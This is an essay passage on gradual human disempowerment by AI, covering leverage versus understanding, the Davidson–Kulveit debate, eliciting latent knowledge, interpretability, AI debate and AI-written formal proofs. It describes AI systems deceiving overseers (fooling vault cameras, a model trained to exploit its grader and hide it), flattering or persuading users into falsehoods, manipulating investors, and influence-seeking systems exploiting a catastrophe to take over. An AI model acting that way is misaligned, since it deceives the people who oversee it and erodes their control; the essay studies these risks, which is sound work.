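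Some researchers dispute that oil harms democracy. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked individual countries over time, some from the nineteenth century, instead of comparing them with each other. They found that relying more on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian, so oil states may be undemocratic for reasons that predate the oil. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and kept much more of the revenue. If they are right, the damage depends on whether the ruler collects the money, as the leverage argument implies.

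The evidence from oil states therefore suggests a tendency that good institutions or a frightened ruler can overcome. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because AI will not run out and could replace the human soldiers and officials that oil states still need. This inference is plausible, but the evidence from oil states does not establish it.

### Separating understanding from leverage

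Comparing people who have only one of these advantages with people who have both or neither gives a rough test of whether each keeps people in control. The table uses three groups from the present or recent past and one from Duvenaud's account of the future.

| | People with leverage | People without leverage |
|---|---|---|
| **People who understand** | Norwegians when their country found oil | Poor people in Equatorial Guinea |
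| **People who do not** | Most voters and shoppers | Nominal owners of a machine economy |

Most voters and shoppers have leverage over systems they do not understand. A shopper who knows nothing about refrigeration can return a faulty refrigerator, and a voter who cannot follow economic policy can help remove a government when prices rise. This leverage gives manufacturers and ministers a reason to keep these people happy, so they employ specialists to use their knowledge on the public's behalf.

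Bargaining leverage may also make mistakes less dangerous. A reader of a post by Tom Davidson, discussed below, suggested that even fairly serious misalignment need not be catastrophic while people remain economically indispensable. Another added that even the worst governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. One exception is the Soviet government, which let millions of peasants starve in the early 1930s although it depended on the grain they grew.

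Poor people in Equatorial Guinea, by contrast, presumably understand who has the oil money but lack the bargaining leverage to get a share of it. Programmers may soon be another test case. When AI learns to write code, a programmer understands her company's software as well as before, but her employer has less reason to give her what she asks for.

Duvenaud imagines a small population with neither understanding nor bargaining leverage. They nominally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's, but they don't understand it, run it or produce anything. At first they live in luxury, because goods and services are cheap. After the economy has doubled enough times, land or energy becomes scarce again. A family's acre then looks "criminally decadent", because the same resources could support perhaps millions of digital beings. Duvenaud admits that he has no decisive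 argument against people keeping a small income forever. If they did lose that income, being needed might have prevented the loss, but understanding the machines would not have.

These comparisons favor leverage, but they make leverage and understanding look more separate than they are. Scarce knowledge is a source of leverage, as with the battery factory's engineers.

### Understanding too late in the production web

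Critch and Russell's production web, described in the previous section, first appeared in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). That version has a worse ending, in which automated companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

Critch calls a process "agent-agnostic" if it reaches much the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. People at the front and back may swap places, and someone who wanders off will hurry to catch up, but the group still arrives. He retells the production web scenario with engineers losing their jobs before managers instead of after them, and the ending stays the same because competition to produce drives every version.

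Some people in the story come to understand the danger, but only after they have lost the leverage to shut the companies down.

Earlier in the story, people have leverage but do not know what to demand. Auditors and board members do not yet understand what is happening, and lawsuits fail because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, who are getting cheap goods. Critch writes that the companies later have "no further need" to appease people, which implies that they needed to until then. By the time people know what to demand, they have lost that leverage. They might have used it if they had understood sooner.

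In another version, governments try to protect their understanding by requiring the companies and their banks to report what they spend, why, and how it will benefit society. Some countries then relax the rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. When some people ask for a shutdown, governments see no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive.

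In the discussion of Critch's post, Christiano could not see why the owners fared so badly if AI mostly did what they wanted. He argued that an AI chief executive serving its shareholders would explain the danger to the board and would try to secure food and oxygen if they ran short. Critch replied that the boards would have told their AI executives to stop checking in, because each meeting slows a company down. Each board gives up some oversight to keep pace with the others, while wishing they would all stop doing so.

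Part of their disagreement was about the word "aligned". Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding 0.9999 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The comparison works only if small errors build up and nobody corrects them. Christiano answered that a system is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they want.

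Christiano also thought that competition would be too weak to force people out. He considered an owner who saves 95 percent of her income in an economy where the average is 99 percent. He estimated that her share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. If growth is proportional to saving, the fall is closer to a third. Either way, she would lose ground very slowly despite spending five times as much of her income as the average owner. Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but feared that companies willing to ignore human values would pull ahead early on.

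Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, argued that a few governments could force a slowdown. He said they already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and that honest AI advisers would warn them in time. Critch still estimated at least a 10 percent chance that a race to the bottom would end in extinction this century, and at most about a 3 percent chance that a single system would take over the world.

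Shulman argues that governments would avoid disaster because they would understand the danger and have the power to act on it. In Critch's story, competition erodes people's understanding before they realize they need it, and dependence then removes their power to act. The exchange makes the story less convincing as a forecast for AI that reliably serves its owners, but the story is still a good example of how people can understand a danger too late to act on it.

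### Leverage without a target

People with leverage still have to decide what to use it for. Suppose a pension fund owns a large stake in the battery factory and wants cleaner groundwater. It has enough votes to replace the directors. Its AI adviser recommends a plan that would halve the reported pollution, and the fund votes for it. The plan does this by moving the monitoring wells to a cleaner part of the site. The directors needed the fund's votes, but the fund used them to lower the reported figure without making the groundwater any cleaner.

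In *What failure looks like*, Christiano imagines something similar on a larger scale. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, and some try to use the profits to change the world. Eventually their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. They are still rich, and other people presumably still want their money, but they can no longer use it for what they care about.

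The shopper with the faulty refrigerator avoids this problem because she can tell for herself that the food is warm. Leverage can replace understanding when results are visible and felt quickly. It works less well when harm develops slowly, or when the people responsible for the results are also the ones reporting them.

People might be unable to take work back from AI even if they knew that things were going badly. Christiano told Filan in a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP that they might have no other way to do the work as efficiently. Better understanding would not make human workers able to compete with AI.

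Voters can also support the right policies without getting them. Duvenaud expects people to vote for politicians who promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, but he thinks competition will leave those politicians no effective way to do it. He also expects governments to become less tolerant of protest. Most people today have jobs to go to, and if 30 or 40 percent of them had nothing to do but agitate, a state might restrict their freedoms in order to survive. Better-informed voters would face the same obstacles, so the problem is not a lack of understanding.

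### Whether owners and leaders would lose power too

Even if most people lost their leverage, a few might keep theirs. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) argues that AI that does what its owners want would concentrate power among fewer people rather than disempower everyone. Wages would disappear, but people would still own companies, land and machines, and AI could invest the income for them.

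Davidson considers what would happen if AI systems earned their own wages. Companies could quickly make more computers to run more copies, so competition might push an AI's pay down to the cost of running it, leaving it nothing to save. If AI systems earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50 percent. To help people who owned nothing, a government could use the tax to give everyone investments and let them spend only the returns. They would then get an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year.

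He also argues that only a few dozen people control the main governments and AI companies, and that they would have strong reasons not to compete until they all lost power. He can imagine everyone losing power even with aligned AI, but he guesses this is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He thinks a gradual process would also give people time to respond.

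Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks the danger remains if "aligned" means that AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. The danger would go away only if the word meant something much more ambitious, such as doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

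Kulveit also pointed out that the value of investments depends on the state's willingness to protect them. Davidson asked why that would matter more than it does today. Another participant answered for Kulveit that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. A population living on investments would be in the pensioner's position. This seems right, though the argument applies more strongly to small shareholders than to people with influence over the government.

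Kulveit's example for leaders was the British monarchy. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, as they did in the Middle Ages, but the king now has almost no say in how the state spends the money. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, leaving the people nominally in charge to approve what it does. If the systems served a president personally, they would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would resist.

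One reader objected that British kings did not lose power so quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and others overthrew James II. The reader thought this looked more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of control. Duvenaud also gives the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Their understanding did not protect them, though some landowners did very well out of coal and city rents.

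Another participant, who wrote as a co-author of the paper, suggested leaders might knowingly give up control of the future. A ruler could accept a deal that kept him rich and powerful for a hundred years and after that put no limits on his AI. If enough rulers accepted such deals, the others would have to do the same to keep up. Davidson thought this scenario still required misaligned AI, because a ruler with aligned AI could leave his affairs to a system that represented his interests.

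They also disagreed about culture. Davidson expects people who own most of the wealth to decide which ideas and entertainment succeed. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what the wealthy want. He suggested that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems producing culture, and that ideas that made their followers less powerful would tend to die out. If Kulveit is right, wealth does not protect people whose goals others can change.

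Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, sides with Kulveit and colleagues. He considers disempowerment the baseline outcome even if each AI system serves its user and developer, because people would keep voluntarily giving AI more power. One of the Kulveit group has also said that he cares about gradual disempowerment partly because it makes an outright takeover more likely, much as a race between developers does.

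Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that everyone would lose power, because it is hard to see why so few people could not cooperate to save themselves. It offers much less reassurance to people who own little, since he agrees that they could lose their influence. It also depends on leaders knowing whom their AI systems serve. When Kulveit said these systems would serve institutions instead of their leaders, Davidson asked why the leaders would not foresee this and change the systems' goals. They could do that only if they understood the systems well enough or had truthful assistants to warn them.

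### Efficiency and autonomy

An owner may be rich and still depend on other people's good behavior. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, Richard Ngo (2026) describes autonomy as not relying on others, or roughly being able to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. He argues that economists pay too little attention to it because they usually study small changes in normal conditions, whereas political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. For example, a tyrant can control a whole society by occasionally executing people for disloyalty, because everyone else tries to prove their loyalty.

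Trade is one of Ngo's five case studies. The United States gained economically by moving manufacturing abroad, but even most of its military supply chains came to depend on Chinese production. The two countries' mutual dependence may make war less likely, but Ngo thinks the United States depends more on China for industrial and military goods than China does on it. So even when two sides need each other, the one that would fare worse without the other's cooperation has less leverage.

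Another case is a tax on the value of land, which many economists favor because it doesn't discourage production. Ngo imagines a community center that owns its building and needs little income. Under an income tax, the center would owe only part of what it earns. Under a land tax, it would owe as much as a business on the same site, so it might have to make more money or close. People can avoid such pressure only if they can get by without meeting market demand.

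This is a useful correction to Davidson's picture of people living on investments. Their income might be large, but they would have little to fall back on if companies stopped paying dividends or the state stopped enforcing their claims. Comprehension helps people stay autonomous because those who can run a power grid or grow food without AI can refuse its owners' terms and still have electricity or food. They would also need the land, equipment and legal right to produce them.

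Ngo's essay does not show how much efficiency people should give up. He has no formal theory of autonomy, and he leaves readers to work out most of the AI examples. He also grants that people who think in economic terms have made some very good forecasts, including the spread of AI and the enormous investment in it. Complete self-sufficiency would make nearly everyone poor. But *All Watched Over* (2026), which warns that power may become concentrated by default, points out that people, institutions and legislators can choose how to trade efficiency against safety and individual autonomy.

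### For whom each matters, and when

Most people own little and run no institutions, so in the long run bargaining leverage matters more to them than understanding does. If nobody needed their work and their votes had no effect, they could understand the economy perfectly and still have no way to change it.

Understanding is most valuable to people while employers, tax offices and politicians still need them. During that time, people could use their leverage to win protections that might outlast it, such as shares in a national fund or courts that can overrule an AI system. They would have to know which protections were worth demanding and demand them early. Norway's courts, press and elections, for example, were already in place when the oil money arrived.

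Large owners and heads of government, by contrast, would keep their shares and offices for longer, and if AI made revolt hopeless, few people could force them out. The greater danger for them is that they could no longer tell whether anyone, or anything, was still carrying out their wishes. Comprehension therefore matters more to them, and it would matter most once other people could no longer correct their mistakes.

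## AI explanations as a remedy and as a further dependence

Leaders and owners who can no longer tell whether anyone is carrying out their wishes might ask an AI system that can. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that if researchers solve alignment, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies will be able to have truthful assistants, much more capable than themselves, that would tell them if they were heading for catastrophe. He also thinks that giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests could solve many of the problems of overseeing a government run largely by AI.

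The AI delegates that Kulveit and colleagues propose would do a similar job, though Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful. Davidson sees less reason for humans to keep making decisions themselves. He compares people who overrule a wiser, well-aligned AI to a ten-year-old making big decisions, and thinks handing decisions over could increase people's effective control. The town with the battery factory might well get cleaner water by relying on a truthful adviser than by relying on its own partial understanding of the coating line.

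The residents would then have AI-mediated understanding, which is knowledge of a system that people have only through an AI's account of it. Weber's streetcar passenger also relies on other people's knowledge, but he could ask a second engineer about the first. The residents have only AI to ask. For its account to protect them, four things have to be true:

1. The AI knows what is happening.
2. It reports what it knows honestly.
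3. People can tell that the report is honest.
4. People want to hear it.

Honest warnings do little good if people can't tell them from false alarms, as with the watchdogs in Christiano's 2021 story. And if people have chosen an adviser that never gives bad news, they won't receive a warning even when they could have verified it. Most of the technical research is about how to get honest reports and recognize them.

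### The vault with cameras

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a story about a vault to explain the difficulty. An AI guards a diamond by operating the vault's locks and machinery, while the owners watch through cameras. The AI predicts what the cameras would show after each possible series of actions and chooses the series whose video looks best to people. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the video still looks fine. An AI that predicts the video well enough probably represents the theft somewhere in its internal calculations, and the owners want it to tell them about the theft.

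The owners could train a part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, rewarding it for correct answers in cases where they know the truth. But if the video is accurate in all of those cases, two very different reporters would do equally well. One translates what the AI knows into ordinary language. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. They disagree only when the video is misleading, and the owners don't know the right answers in those cases.

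The owners can also stage every theft they can think of and train the reporter on those. But the reporter might then learn to imitate people who know those tricks, and it would still miss a new one. Christiano and his co-authors also consider rewarding reporters for being simple or fast, in the hope that honest reporting is simpler or faster than imitation. But they note that an AI may use concepts so unlike human ones that translating them is harder than predicting what a person would believe. In early 2022 they held a contest that drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but nobody produced a full solution.

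Earlier work on eliciting latent knowledge looked for a method that would work in the worst case, and real systems may be easier. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in a question. They then trained simple detectors to read the correct answer from the models' internal activity. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates true statements from false ones, the best method recovered 89 percent of what was lost when Bob appeared, and 75 percent on questions harder than those it had trained on. A model can therefore hold the right answer while giving the wrong one, and people can sometimes recover it. But the researchers could confirm that their detectors worked only because they already knew the answers, and people who rely on an AI for answers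 they can't check would have no such test.

### Reading the system directly

An AI may also give a false account of itself without intending to deceive. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to add in some other way. The method it described is a valid way to add, but anyone who believed the account would be wrong about how the model does it.

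Interpretability research examines a system's internal calculations to try to find out how the system reaches its answers, so it doesn't depend on the system's own account. This research was far from complete in early 2025, when Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Even partial methods can expose something a model is hiding. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find the problem. Three succeeded, using methods that included interpretability and searching the training data. The fourth team failed, and it could only converse with the model.

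Citizens and foreign governments would usually be in the fourth team's position. Davidson describes how this could block an agreement between two countries. One country's AI would have to inspect all of the other AI's training data and code before trusting it, but the second country would refuse because the inspecting AI might pass its secrets to the first. Each AI would therefore have to pass an inspection before it could inspect the other.

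Interpretability can also require delegating more to AI. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in a much smaller model, GPT-2 XL, and then score the explanations. Only a little over 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1. No person will read 307,200 explanations, let alone the number needed for a current model, so people would rely on one AI to explain the parts and another to select the explanations that matter. And if developers trained a model on what these methods revealed, the methods might become less informative, as the written reasoning did in Google's accidental training run.

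### Setting two systems against each other

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI Safety via Debate*, suggest having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. They hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. For example, one system might tell a town that a factory's new solvent is safe. Its opponent replies that the solvent has reached the groundwater, and names a well that contains it. The first system then has to answer the claim about that well. The dispute narrows until a resident acting as judge can settle it by checking one thing, such as a laboratory reading, without having to study the whole factory.

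In theory, debate makes a weak judge much stronger. Suppose the judge can handle only problems that a computer could solve quickly, in a time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. If both debaters play perfectly, the judge can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, a class that probably contains much harder problems, including which player would win from a given position in many board games.

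The theory assumes that an honest debater can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 how this can fail. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, but neither side knows which. The honest debater can say that the argument must contain a mistake but cannot point to it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proves that a different format avoids the problem under certain assumptions, one of which is roughly that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in how likely each step is.

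Debate between AI systems gives people a reason to believe an account, but not the understanding they would need to manage without those systems. After a good debate about whether a factory design is safe, a judge may know which side was right and still be unable to design a safe factory.

### Whether AI help improves people's judgment

Experiments suggest that debate between AI systems somewhat improves people's judgment. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge factual claims about Covid-19 and climate change with help from either a debate between two AI systems or a single AI arguing for one side. Debate improved accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points compared with the single adviser. On Covid-19, people with mainstream beliefs gained about 15 points, while those who began as skeptics, and most needed correcting, gained about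 5. The researchers could also look up the answers, whereas people in disempowerment scenarios need help with questions that nobody has settled.

People can consult a knowledgeable AI assistant without learning what they need from it. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home. They often left out details the models needed, or received a correct suggestion and didn't adopt it. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting those details from users. But a failure this large, with honest advice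 on a subject people care about, casts doubt on the idea that a knowledgeable assistant will keep its user informed.

Training an AI to be convincing may make its explanations less accurate, so that how convincing they are becomes a worse guide to whether they are true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people. Training models specifically to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27 percent. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

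### Advisers that tell people what they want to hear

People may also choose the less truthful adviser. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

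Davidson bases his strongest version of gradual disempowerment on this kind of preference. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, with hundreds of other firms adapting their models for particular customers. People come to care little about what happens 20 years from now and don't want to hear that humanity is squandering its future, so most use AI that plays this down. A few firms sell truthful AI, but their rivals deny that it is any more truthful, and the public ignores rigorous studies showing that it is. Companies eventually deceive themselves about their own products, so even their owners and employees lack honest advice. States prefer AI that justifies their competition with other states. Nobody who could stop the approaching disaster is warned about it.

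In this version of the scenario, developers know how to build a truthful assistant, and people are free to ask for one. Lost comprehension would still be a cause of the disaster, because leaders who had listened to such an assistant could have acted. But better methods for detecting honesty would not have helped people who preferred not to know.

Davidson finds the story more convincing than he expected, though he doesn't think it poses a very large risk. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. Employees would have strong reasons to want the truth, and a company could keep truthful models for its own use while selling flattering ones. That arrangement would help employees more than customers. It suggests a future in which a few people are well informed and everyone else is content but less informed, which is close to the concentration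 of power that Davidson fears more.

A reader of his notes drew a comparison with the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire despite his hostility to the aristocracy because no writer who flattered aristocrats was nearly as witty. AI would make wit easy to produce. The reader took some comfort from this, because if AI on both sides were equally engaging, people would choose the side they found more appealing, which might well be the one that favored keeping people in charge. The same reasoning suggests that a truthful adviser would lose an advantage. Kings tolerated some honest ministers because they were also the able ones, and with AI a flatterer could be just as able.

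### Trusting a proof before anyone understands it

Formal proofs give mathematicians an unusually good way to rely on an AI they don't understand. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do nearly all of this checking, most often with a system called Lean. The author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. This check requires no understanding of why the proof works and doesn't depend on the author's motives. An AI could pad the proof with pointless steps, but it could not get an invalid step past a sound kernel.

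People used to write formal proofs by hand, and the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in it on four grounds:

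- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's main mathematical library.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several checking programs, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, had accepted the proof.

The Riemann hypothesis had been proved, but nobody could explain the proof. Alpöge first said a readable version would run to over 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as 60,000. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the mathematician Maksym Radziwill complained that the goal of mathematics is to answer "why?" and that this proof does not do so at all. The Association for Human Mathematics'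 *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that scientists are being asked to entrust their research to machines that AI companies control. It also says that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. Checks completed later that day largely answered the objection about certainty, but they have no bearing on the one about corporate control.

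Mathematicians who know only that the hypothesis is true can use it in other proofs, but they cannot adapt the method of its proof to a new problem or tell which of the proof's 17 million lines matter. Their understanding is close to the lowest grade of comprehension, which is being able to predict without knowing why.

People also have to check that the formal statement of a theorem means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The actual theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero refutes the version in the post. An expert would spot this immediately, but other statements are much harder to check.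 One AI-written proof, which classifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

### How mathematicians recovered the understanding

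People have been able to catch up when a proof was shorter. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a discovery about two basic problems in computer science: deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The textbook methods take time proportional to *n*² and *n*³, respectively, where *n* is the length of the list or the number of points. After decades of failing to do much better, researchers had assumed that nobody could, and used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

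An Anthropic employee asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead found an algorithm that refutes both assumptions, in a session with no human input. In September 2026, Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who worked to understand it, simplified and strengthened it, derived new consequences and wrote a paper for which they take full responsibility. The exponents fall only slightly, to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An Anthropic model certified the main results in Lean after they finished writing, so in this case people understood the proof before a machine checked it.

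In mid-October, Karingula and Lovett (2026) published *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, which gives a simpler argument with weaker exponents. They developed it with the help of many AI agents. Its central idea can be explained in a paragraph. The algorithm needs only some of the entries in a large table, where each entry is a sum of products. It computes each entry it needs by adding six products from a shared pool and then subtracting one product used only for that entry. Every product in the pool serves *k* different entries, so the pool needs only 6/*k* products per entry, or about 7 for every 100 entries when *k* is 81. The algorithm applies this rule repeatedly to smaller blocks and skips whatever it doesn't need.

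Someone who grasps this can look for other problems with the same structure, which she could not have done with only a certificate of correctness. Here AI helped produce the understanding as well as the result. But the people involved were already experts. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success, so they were unusually well placed to understand what the AI had done. Anticipatory disinvestment could leave fewer people with the experience to understand such work.

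Experts also have to judge what a correct theorem means in practice, which a proof checker such as Lean cannot do. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers with machine-checked proofs about lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. One describes a new attack. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a blog post, points out that formal correctness does not show that an attack is practical. People turned to cryptographers to assess that. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that against current US standards the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones. The attack matters because it shows that larger keys would add less security than cryptographers had believed. The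 group expects the attack to improve and recommends continuing to adopt the new standards.

When findings are secret, outsiders cannot check even the mathematics. In a joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had found separate weaknesses in cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and they are consulting the US government on what to disclose and when. There are good reasons not to publish a way to break encryption, but for now everyone else has to take the companies' and the government's word for how serious the weaknesses are.

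### Why law and economic policy have no such check

Suppose an AI adviser tells the town that a new tax on the factory would leave residents better off. A proof checker could not verify this claim, because it has no agreed formal statement. The adviser could define "better off" as a higher median income and prove that the tax raises income in some economic model. But median income would be a proxy for residents' welfare, and it might not reflect the state of the groundwater. The model would also rest on assumptions about how owners and workers behave, and the proof could not show that those assumptions are true of the town.

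Length is also a much bigger problem for a policy argument than for a proof. If every step of a proof is valid, the conclusion is as certain as the premises, even after 17 million lines. But the steps of a policy argument are only probable. If it has 20 independent steps, each 95 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 36 percent. A skilled persuader can make each step look sound on its own, like the dishonest debater whose argument has a flaw that nobody can find.

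A legislature could write some parts of the law, such as its rules on welfare benefits, as code and have a machine prove that no claimant falls under two contradictory rules, or that the agency's software pays what the statute prescribes. This would be valuable if AI drafted the rules, since the proofs would catch errors that no human reader would. They would not show whether the rules were fair, or whether the legislature would have wanted them if it had understood their effects.

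The town could judge the adviser by its results, keeping a record of its forecasts and trusting it more when they came true. This works best for forecasts that can be checked soon. The flattering AI in Davidson's story would pass such a test, because it is accurate about whatever people can verify and misleading only about the distant future.

Some of the adviser's claims can be checked without following its reasoning. Residents who know no chemistry can take water from wells they have chosen themselves and send it to two laboratories that don't use the same AI. They would learn whether the adviser was right about the groundwater this year, but not whether it was right about how the factory will affect the town over the next thirty years.

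## When lost understanding becomes irreversible

Suppose the adviser turns out to have been wrong about those thirty years, and the town wants its own people to run the factory again. Whether they can depends on what they have forgotten by then, or never learned. People could lose at least four abilities: to improve the measures that guide their decisions, to run essential services without AI, to tell true warnings from false ones, and to notice that they have lost control. Accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to treat these losses as a single threshold, but they need not happen in that order, and some would be much easier to reverse than others.

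Whether people can recover a lost ability depends on whether they can manage without it for as long as relearning takes. A town that needed ten years to relearn how to run its waterworks could not go without running water for that long.

### Improving the measures

*What failure looks like* describes a stage at which flawed measures become too hard to patch. By then, people no longer know what a measure leaves out or what they could use instead. In principle they could recover by studying the system, but repairing even a familiar measure is slow. Police crime records in England and Wales were still incomplete after a decade of audits. The inspectors already understood the crimes being recorded, so people who first had to relearn their subject would need longer.

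The engineers would also be studying a battery factory that kept changing. Suppose the factory as it is today would take ten years to understand, and each year the AI system makes changes that take another six months to understand. After ten years, the engineers would still have five years of changes to study. During those five years, the system would add another two and a half years of study, and so on, so they would catch up after twenty years. If a system takes *S* years to understand now and each year of changes adds *g* years of study, catching up takes *S*/(1 − *g*) years. With *g* at 0.9, the engineers would need a century. With *g* at 1 or more, they would never catch up.

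Freezing the factory's design would bring the time back down to ten years. People can therefore probably recover this ability if they can halt a system's development, but otherwise they may not.

### Running essential services without AI

Keeping the electricity on and the hospitals open by hand takes knowledge, practised staff and suitable equipment. Part II of Christiano's essay describes what happens when a society no longer has these. He worries that training will produce some AI systems that seek influence for themselves. They would perform well in training because that is a good way to gain influence, and at first they would be useful and look harmless.

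Christiano does not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many different goals could lead a system to do so, which makes this outcome more likely. But developers improve systems gradually, so a system might already have roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

The danger becomes acute once people "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. Until then, the systems gain by cooperating with existing institutions, but past that point they may gain more from whatever influence a catastrophe would leave them. Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because a society that could barely recover in an ordinary year could not recover then. A few systems go wrong, the disruption pushes others into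 conditions unlike any they trained on, and frightened people make matters worse. Rebuilding would be harder than after other disasters because the survivors would share the world with capable systems that they probably could not get rid of.

Only part of this argument depends on AI seeking influence. A society that cannot run its power stations by hand is in danger from any widespread fault, including an ordinary software error. Once the power is off, even two years of relearning would be too long, since people need water within days. If the systems keep working, people can relearn in stages, with human staff running one district while AI runs the rest, so Kaczynski's warning about suicide need not apply. But Christiano thinks preparing for a sudden failure would take a deliberate, large-scale effort to reduce dependence, which might be very expensive.

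### How the United States relearned to make Fogbank

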